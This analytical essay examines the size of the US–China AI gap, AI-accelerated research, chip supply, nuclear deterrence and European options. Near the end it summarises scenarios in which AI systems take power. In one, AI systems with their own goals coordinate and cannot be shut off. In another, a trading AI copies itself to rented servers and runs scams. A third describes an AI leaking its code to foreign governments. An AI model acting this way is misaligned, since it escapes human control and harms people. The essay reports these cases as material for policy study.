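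Epoch AI gives a second reason why the gap may be larger than it looks. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their public scores. The ECI includes many public benchmarks, so it probably overstates the ability of Chinese models somewhat. Both problems suggest that four months is too low an estimate of the gap in general ability, but neither provides a reliable correction.

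### Who does the measuring

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. After an earlier CAISI test of DeepSeek's models, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report on the test was clear that "American AI dominates". He used the report as evidence for the administration's policies.

American officials can also benefit from describing the gap as small. Lutnick wanted to show that American policy was working, whereas the House committees wanted Congress to act and stressed how close China had come. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot gain customers by appearing close to the frontier. The editors who published the CNAS translation told readers that the text came from confrontational thinking and did not represent objective facts.

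CAISI describes its method in enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic, but they cannot rerun its private tests. Keeping tests private prevents contamination but requires people to trust the tester. Agreement between organisations with different interests makes the results more credible. UK AISI, which works for another government, reached almost the same result as CAISI on GLM-5.2, though Britain is a close American ally. No neutral or EU institution has published a comparable measurement.

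### Where European models stand

Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, is the highest-scoring model from a European-owned company in Epoch AI's September data, with 142.5 points. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, so Mistral was about 16 months behind the American frontier. Allowing for the margin of error, the lag could be 13 to 17 months. A Chinese model passed the same level in July 2025, which put Mistral nine months behind China.

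Mistral used to be much closer. Its Large 2 model of July 2024 scored about the same as a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was three and a half months old. Medium 3, from May 2025, was nearly eight months behind. Mistral's models have improved by about 15 points since mid-2024, but the American frontier has risen by more than 30. By 1 September 2026, Mistral Medium 3.5 was 20 points below Fable 5 and almost 15 below Kimi K3. At the American pace, 15 points is slightly more than a year's progress.

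By these scores, the most capable model a European government could have run on its own computers was Chinese. The scores do not cover price, privacy or how well a model handles European languages, any of which could make Mistral the better choice for a particular customer.

Google DeepMind is the main exception to this European weakness, if it counts as European. It is based in London, and one of Epoch AI's datasets lists its Gemini models as both American and British. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model when it came out in November 2025. But Google owns DeepMind, so European customers who use Gemini still depend on an American supplier.

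## Whether a lead grows or shrinks

Most careful estimates from 2026 put American models four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the lead in 2028 will be three months or two years. More compute, higher revenue and AI that speeds up research help American companies extend their lead. Chinese companies catch up by learning from American work, making more chips and finding more efficient methods.

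The US lead has shrunk before. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022. By early 2025 it was down to months. Chow's suggestion that new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba in July 2026 had cut it to weeks was premature, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned out to be four to five months behind on general ability. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.

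### A simple model of the gap

The model below is the author's own illustration, not a forecast. Let *g* be the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each year the gap changes by

leader's speed − follower's own speed − *k* × *g*.

The follower's own speed is what it would gain each year from its own chips and engineers. The rate of capability transfer, *k*, measures how fast it learns from the leader. If *k* is 0.5, a follower that is 8 points behind gains 4 points a year this way. A follower that is further behind gains more, because it has more to copy. The gap stops changing when transfer cancels out the leader's extra speed, which happens when

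*g* = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) / *k*.

The American frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scores. If the follower's own speed is 10 points a year and *k* is 0.5, the gap settles at 8 points, or about seven months at the leader's pace. The 10 and the 0.5 are guesses chosen to produce roughly today's gap.

Suppose AI-automated research then doubles the leader's speed to 28 points a year. The gap grows toward 36 points, or about 15 months at the new pace, but after two years it has reached only 26 points, or 11 months. If *k* also doubles, to 1, the gap settles at 18 points, or just under eight months. That is almost the same lead in months as before the speed-up, although each month would represent twice as much progress.

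The lead in months would shrink at first. Six months after the leader doubles its speed, with *k* still at 0.5, the gap in points has grown from 8 to 14. But the follower is only about six months behind instead of seven, because it is still passing through levels that the leader reached at its old pace. A shrinking lead in months can therefore be an early effect of a leader pulling away.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

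The best evidence that an American company has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

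The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

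Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing to build over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

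When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure is probably better for comparing countries, because Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the best American model, whoever makes it. In the model, a leader that is 1.4 times as fast is about nine months ahead after two years and eventually about 12 months ahead.

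Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. That month, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

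A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be right. If each advance is harder to find than the one before, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Speeding up one part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and less than that if the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The two statements also had different purposes. A finding of acceleration in a safety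 report could oblige the company to take more precautions, while an interview about new products is a chance to impress customers.

Anthropic has been more cautious than METR about its own acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

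AI progress can speed up because of a new method, even without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem in many steps before they answer, a new method that DeepSeek and others quickly learned. A speed-up that comes from running a huge number of AI researchers is harder to copy, because a follower needs the chips to run them as well as the idea.

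### What more compute and revenue add

Anthropic expects a lead in compute to turn into a lead in algorithms, and Egan likewise expects a cycle that makes it harder and harder for other countries to catch up.

Falling compute requirements help shrink a lead. By one estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, China could reach today's American level of ability in about 25 months with the compute it has now, or in about 15 months if its compute doubled every year. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese companies get each new algorithm as soon as American ones do.

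Both results are close to Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. The actual gap is four to eight months, so other factors must be narrowing it. Chinese companies may be copying American models, using chips that the count misses or doing better engineering. American companies also spend a large part of their compute on serving customers, so their advantage in compute for research is smaller than nine to one.

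OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms. But The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Investors are therefore paying for much of the American build-out. If they cut their funding, American companies would have to slow down long before Chinese ones matched their revenue.

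### How many chips China can make

Chinese companies need far more good chips than China can make. Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an independent study for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Together, these figures put Huawei's compute at about 4% of Nvidia's, which matches the first forecast for 2026.

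The forecasts differ after 2026. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. If Nvidia's output keeps growing at a steady rate, a constant four-year lag would keep Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's instead of halving that share. Neither figure covers the whole competition, because Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Cambricon also make chips.

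Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can, and Somala and Bye think China probably won't make its own EUV machines before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 at full speed. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, which Nvidia is expected to do in 2028.

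In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). That month it also postponed its global rollout of AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, that makes Anthropic's second scenario, in which Huawei data centres spread through poorer countries, less likely.

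Huawei's AI chip sales so far are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about three-quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, holds about a ninth of the Ascend chips sold.

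### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips that they cannot legally import. In the largest case that Anthropic mentions, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each H100-equivalent cost $40,000, including its share of the server's cost, the servers would hold about 60,000 H100-equivalents, or a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The charges are unproven, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

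Renting chips abroad is easier to document because it was legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, train their best models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November with its own rule.

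In the model, the November rule lowers the follower's own speed, while licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China raise it. The rule will take time to affect benchmark scores, because Chinese companies can still release models they trained on rented chips before it took effect.

### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Jeffrey Ding warns that the controls could backfire by helping China build its own chip industry, and Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Nvidia held 34% of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei held 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown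 AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to reach a 90% share.

But market share is a poor measure of how much compute China has. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of the IDC figures, says that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, 86% more. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by about 265,000, so Huawei replaced only half of what Nvidia lost, and other Chinese makers had to supply the rest. China could become 90% self-sufficient and still have less compute than it would have had with free access to Nvidia.

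Chinese chips are also less useful for training the best models, the work that matters most to the gap. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese companies held more than half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still dominated this training.

Anthropic replies to critics of the controls that China began investing heavily in chips years earlier. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's own industry. Anthropic is right that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. But the controls have given Huawei more customers, which government money does not guarantee.

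Controls could slow China down now and speed it up later. Suppose they cut the follower's own speed from 10 points a year to 7 for four years, and then a stronger Chinese chip industry raises it to 13. With the leader at 14 points a year and *k* at 0.5, the lead would grow from seven months to 11 by the end of 2030, then shrink to five by the end of 2032. Whether the controls are worth it depends on how soon AI transforms military power.

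### What is known about distillation

Distillation is an ordinary way to train a model. The dispute is over how much Chinese companies have gained by using it on American models without permission.

Some evidence comes from China itself. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own systems for producing training data. It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which the companies depend. These statements make it likely that distillation is common, but they do not show how many months it saves.

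The claims about scale come mainly from the affected American companies. Anthropic reports thousands of fraudulent accounts and says that Chinese companies get near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned the practice. The White House has issued a memo on it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. These responses show that politicians take the companies seriously, but they are not independent evidence of the scale.

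Anthropic also says that Chinese companies use American models to speed up their own research. An engineer in Hangzhou who uses Claude to write training code gains from American progress without distilling the model. If American models become better at AI research, this help will become more valuable, and *k* may rise just as the leader accelerates. American companies could prevent that by keeping their best research models to themselves, but they would lose sales.

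Transfer also depends partly on chips. Anthropic points out that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to distil a model effectively. Chip controls that lower the follower's own speed could therefore also lower *k*.

### What each scenario has to assume

The table applies the model to several possible futures. All start with a gap of 8 points, and speeds are in points a year.

| What changes | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | *k* | Lead after two years | Lead in the long run |
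|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 months | 7 months |
| The leader doubles its speed | 28 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 months | 15 months |
| The leader doubles its speed and transfer doubles | 28 | 10 | 1 | 7 months | 8 months |
| The leader doubles its speed and transfer halves | 28 | 10 | 0.25 | 14 months | 31 months |
| Both double their own speed | 28 | 20 | 0.5 | 6 months | 7 months |
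| Chip controls slow the follower | 14 | 7 | 0.5 | 10 months | 12 months |
| All transfer stops | 14 | 10 | 0 | 14 months | Keeps growing |

Anthropic's long lead is hard to reach by 2028 through policy alone. At present speeds, the lead would take about 18 months to grow to 12 months, even if Chinese companies learned nothing more from American ones. No government could stop this transfer of knowledge completely, because much of it happens through published research. The long lead becomes more plausible if American research also speeds up. If that research doubled in speed and transfer halved, the lead after two years would be 14 months, still short of the top of Anthropic's range. With the same doubling and no transfer, it would be 19 months.

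Its second scenario, in which China is a few months behind, requires either transfer that keeps up with American progress or faster research in China too. Chinese companies could automate their own research, although they have fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. Loose export controls would make it easier for them to get more chips.

*AI 2027* assumes a much bigger American acceleration, which Chinese companies cannot match by ordinary copying, so China steals an American AI system. In the model, a theft closes the gap once but doesn't change either side's speed. If the leader improves by 28 points a year and the follower keeps today's speed and transfer rate, the leader is six months ahead again after a year. The effect would last longer if the thief also used the stolen system to speed up its own research.

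*Europe 2031* depends on *k* falling and staying low, because Europe could otherwise manage with models that were some months old. In the story, *k* falls because the United States and China jointly ban open-weight frontier models. OpenAI's most pessimistic scenario, in which China leads in models as well as chips, requires China's own speed to exceed America's. Given Huawei's output, that is the hardest assumption to defend, at least before 2030.

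### Which measurements would tell them apart

Today's gap is not enough to tell which of these futures is coming. A follower with an own speed of 12 and a *k* of 0.25 would be 8 points behind, as would one with an own speed of 6 and a *k* of 1. If the leader doubled its speed, its lead over the first follower, which copies less, would be 13 months after two years and 27 months in the long run. Its lead over the second would be about nine months both after two years and in the long run.

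The time Chinese companies take to match each new American model would help to show whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. If that time stays at five or six months while American progress speeds up, transfer or Chinese research must be speeding up too. If each new model takes longer to match than the last, the lead is growing. Private tests would measure this time most reliably.

The crackdown on distillation is a natural experiment, and Ahmed lists it with export controls among the pressures that could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. At present speeds, *k* would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.19 to produce the 18-month lead that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic expects without distillation. The lead would then grow by only two months in the first year, no more than the difference between two ways of measuring it. So even if Chhabra is right, it could take several years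 of scores to confirm it.

Estimates of the leader's speed would improve if METR or a similar group repeated its study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and could publish more of the evidence. Outsiders can also watch the price of compute. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested in May 2026 that this price should rise if algorithms are improving quickly compared with the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. He thought it might already be rising. Growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise the price, so it is useful only alongside benchmark scores. For China's own speed, the most useful figure is the total computing power of the chips Huawei and its Chinese rivals ship each year.

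## Whether leading in AI would settle the long-run balance of power

A lead of a few months, or even two years, would matter for decades only if the leader turned it into power that outlasted the lead. The three main ways it might do this are by gaining a military advantage that nobody could resist, outgrowing all other economies, or controlling systems that other countries cannot do without.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a military lead

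China can destroy American cities, and it could still do so after losing every battle at sea. This weakens a prediction quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs, who had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

The political scientist James Fearon builds on this point in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons protect it well against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the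 stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To end nuclear deterrence, AI would have to let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. In the podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss another possibility, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire.

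Destroying the weapons first would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines and 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each one. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate whether it would work.

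A missile shield has a similar problem. If it stopped 99% of 300 warheads, three would still get through. The enemy could also add decoys, use missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. To protect the command networks, Fearon suggests disconnecting them more thoroughly from other computers and sending orders with printed tables of random codes. An attack on the networks would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

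### Whether countermeasures would come in time

In *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that today's forces will stay safe. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea detection ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, detection would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

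One possible breakthrough is the use of very sensitive magnetic sensors to detect a submarine's metal hull. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make such sensors more practical at sea. Russia and three NATO countries rely on submarines being hard to find, so the breakthrough would affect more countries than the United States and China.

Fearon argues that a threatened country would adapt. For example, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea he credits to his co-author Andrew Lim. But a country has to know about a threat before it can respond, and Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important military discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs.

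Even a secret discovery would leave a lot of visible work to do. A country that learned how to detect submarines would still have to make the sensors, spread them over the oceans and build enough weapons to hit every target at once. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, assumes that armed forces will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. A lead of six or even 18 months would probably be too short for all this. A lead that grew into decades of extra science would be more dangerous, because the rival might not understand what it had to defend against.

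A short lead is more useful for cyberattacks, because they need no new factories. An attacker could also do better than the 33% in the example if a single software flaw disabled many launchers at once. But countries can protect their command networks in advance, even without knowing exactly what an attacker will discover.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable. This is a fair reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives no reason to expect deterrence to fail, because unknown inventions could also help the defender.

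The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that the first country to reach AGI would keep its monopoly almost for ever. The history of nuclear weapons is a reason for caution about this claim. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An AI monopoly would last only if the leader could prevent its rivals from catching up, and a nuclear-armed rival could resist.

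An article in Lawfare argues that the case for an AI race is weak whether or not nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins.

Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Fearon expects AI to help armies take or defend territory in conventional wars, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, so the others would depend on French or American protection against a nuclear power with much better AI.

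Deterrence also protects a country against only some kinds of defeat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment could mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China is no longer a great power. Nuclear weapons could deter an invasion meant to overthrow the party, but they could not stop other economies from growing much faster than China's.

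### When an early start in growth leads to dominance

Suppose countries A and B have economies of the same size, each growing by 2% a year. AI raises A's growth to 10%, and B gets the same AI a year later. The table shows how large A's economy is compared with B's in two cases, one where B also grows by 10% from then on and one where B never grows by more than 7%.

| Years after A's growth speeds up | B reaches 10% growth | B reaches only 7% growth |
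|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| 10 | 1.08 times | 1.38 times |
| 30 | 1.08 times | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 1.08 times | 4.2 times |

A stays 8% larger if both countries grow at the same rate. If A's growth rate remains three percentage points higher, A eventually becomes dominant, and it would do so even if both countries had started on the same day.

For one country to produce more than the rest of the world combined, its growth advantage would have to be very large or last a long time. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 10% a year and everyone else by 7%, it would take 40 years to reach half of world output. If it grew by 30% and everyone else by 10%, it would take less than seven.

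Growth that keeps accelerating would make a short lead more valuable. Suppose countries A and B start with economies of the same size, and A's grows by 10% in its first year with advanced AI, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. If B follows the same path one year later, A's economy will be about twice as large as B's after ten years. The gap widens even though B's AI is never more than a year behind, because the economy grows more in each successive year. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought finds it plausible that a leader could outgrow everyone else in this way.

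Such a lead would shrink again when growth slowed. If both economies ended up growing by 5% a year, a one-year delay would leave A's economy only 5% larger than B's, and if growth stopped, B would catch up completely. A would stay dominant only if it had used its temporary advantage to take something that B could not get later, such as territory, scarce minerals or control of B's government.

How fast AI could make economies grow is very uncertain. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run no more than 2,500 times as large as any so far. That is growth of 26% a year, so a country with a one-year lead would have an economy 26% larger than that of a rival that started out equal. This would be a big advantage, but not enough to dominate the rival.

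A lasting difference in growth would therefore need a lasting cause, such as the leader having much more compute or being better at putting AI to use. Jeffrey Ding considers the latter decisive. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute, close to America's estimated advantage over China, would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They wrote for OpenAI, which would benefit if governments concluded that more compute did have this effect.

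A much larger economy can pay for allies, aid and a better-equipped army, but Fearon points out that it would not let a country conquer a nuclear state.

### Control of what others need

The leader might instead gain power by supplying AI, chips or cloud services that other countries cannot replace. This requires no war and could work even against a nuclear state. It works best if those countries have built their hospitals, banks and armed forces around one system.

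When a country uses its control over a key supply, it gives customers a reason to become less dependent on it. Before the First World War, Germany depended on natural saltpetre to make explosives. Pruet and colleagues note that the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, reduced that dependence. American chip controls have similarly brought Huawei new customers.

AI could help countries end such dependence faster. Researchers are already using it to look for alternatives to rare earths, which China now uses as leverage. If AI becomes good at finding substitutes, controlling a scarce material or machine may not give a country leverage for as long as it used to. A country that sold the best AI would have to keep improving it to stay indispensable, and customers who needed only last year's model could switch to another supplier.

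### How many futures depend on a US–China race

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes eight futures. The futures differ in whether one country or company leads AGI development or several compete closely, and in who gains from the result.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development is halted |
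|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leader | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s scenario comes closest to Anthropic's hopes for a long American lead. In it, other countries develop AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in using it. American growth and military power then reinforce each other. RAND compares this with American dominance after the Cold War and with Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Both leads brought great power for decades, but other countries eventually caught up with Britain.

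Some scenario labels are ambiguous. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up roughly equal, which counts as a gain for China because America has lost its advantage. In The Corked Bottle, a treaty is supposed to stop AGI development, but both governments secretly continue it. Pavel and colleagues do not know whether staying ahead in AI would bring a geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

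They tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood. A race between the United States and China is central to two of the eight scenarios. In Cold War 2, the race continues without a winner, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, China considers military action because it fears falling behind for good. The rivalry affects four others, but something else decides the outcome, such as cooperation among democracies or a treaty after an accident.

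The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They vary mainly in whether AI-automated research speeds up progress and whether one developer or several dominate.

| Scenario | What shapes events | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stops improving quickly | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | Five American companies dominate | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
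| Diplomacy | An AI escapes and governments cooperate | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | The United States and China compete for military AI | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

Only one of the five scenarios is mainly about a US–China race, although rivalry also speeds up Take-off and complicates Diplomacy. In Plateau, policymakers stop talking about an arms race once they decide that AI will not be decisive in war. Plateau has held up poorly, because it has AI progress slowing by late 2026, when Anthropic's was speeding up.

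The side with the better AI does not win in either ending of "Arms race". In "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan, each side attacks the other's data centres, and the story ends with Washington threatening to treat any further strike as a nuclear one. In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear war unless the United States halts its secret AI programmes. Washington makes concessions despite having the stronger AI, much as Fearon's auction would predict.

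Neither superpower trusts the other to keep that agreement, so the EU and several neutral countries set up inspections. The EU argues that it cannot monitor AI it does not understand, and gets permission to build its own advanced systems under joint American and Chinese supervision. Although it has not won any part of the race, Europe becomes a third power because both rivals need an inspector.

The UK Government Office for Science first published its five scenarios for AI in 2030 in 2023. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries get on. The main problems are unpredictable open models, job losses, widespread misuse, reliance on a system too capable to test fully, and AI that disappoints. International relations affect all five scenarios, but none is mainly about a race between the United States and China.

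A US–China race is central to three of the 18 scenarios in the three sets. This shows that people who set out to imagine a wide range of futures often find that something else matters more, though the count doesn't measure how likely such a race is.

### Futures in which companies hold the power

In "Silicon blackmail", the second ending of Big AI, an American order restricts open-weight models, and Brussels enforces its technology laws more harshly. Two of the five leading American companies suspend their services in Europe. By 2028 the other three threaten to leave unless the EU weakens its rules. The Commission refuses, and within weeks American companies begin pausing their operations across the EU.

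The threat to leave works only if the companies act together, because any company that stayed could take the others' customers. The scenario therefore assumes that the companies have informally agreed not to compete. It also assumes that European customers have few alternatives, because Washington has restricted open-weight models and Europeans distrust Chinese ones. In *The agent economy*, a European company builds a competitive model in time. One American company leaves, the other four stay, and Europe manages well enough.

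Companies have less power over their own governments. In June 2026 Anthropic disagreed with the US order to block foreigners from its newest models, but obeyed it. A company would need more than good products and foreign customers to escape that kind of control. Fearon cites a 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson and two co-authors on how a small group might seize power with AI workers secretly loyal to one person, especially if those workers also ran robots and drones. The plotters could be company leaders, but also generals or a head of state.

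Regulation can also increase corporate power. In Licensed utopia, governments agree on strict safety rules and a 25% tax on AI, but only a few companies obtain licences. When the EU proposes keeping the most advanced models in secure public data centres, the companies and some other governments object that this would slow innovation. The world becomes safer and richer but depends on a few suppliers.

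### Futures in which AI systems hold the power

In RAND's "AGI Coup" scenario, companies and armed forces give AI more and more responsibility because those that hesitate fall behind. The AI systems have their own goals, work together and become so essential that people cannot switch them off. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how such a coup would unfold. They also describe a quieter version in which people voluntarily hand over decisions because AI is more efficient.

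In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI called Nova, told to make quick profits from trading, copies itself to rented servers and earns about $140,000, mostly through scams, before people shut it down. The damage is minor, but the incident frightens governments into cooperating. A more capable system might leave them no time to cooperate, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country with a decisive lead could put itself above all others, but that a superintelligence the country could not control might take that position instead. An AI could also end its creator's lead without defeating its creator. They quote a suggestion that it might send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments with little to lose, and offer to help them dominate the world.

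Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. His case for nuclear deterrence assumes that an attacker has cities it does not want to lose, and an AI with copies in many countries might not care about any city.

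## What a European third path would require

On a third path, Europe would have access to AI and control over its use without needing permission from Washington or Beijing. French nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but they don't give Europe a say in who may use an American AI model or at what price. People who call for a third path have at least four different programmes in mind, which differ enormously in cost and sometimes conflict.

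### Four programmes with one name

Some want Europe to build its own frontier models. France, Germany and the European Commission have announced a Frontier AI Initiative, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* proposes a "CERN for AI", a research institution with its own large supply of compute, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The best argument for this institution is that the leading companies all pursue similar methods, so a public laboratory that tried neglected ones might find something safer, and the US government could not cut off Europe's access to it.

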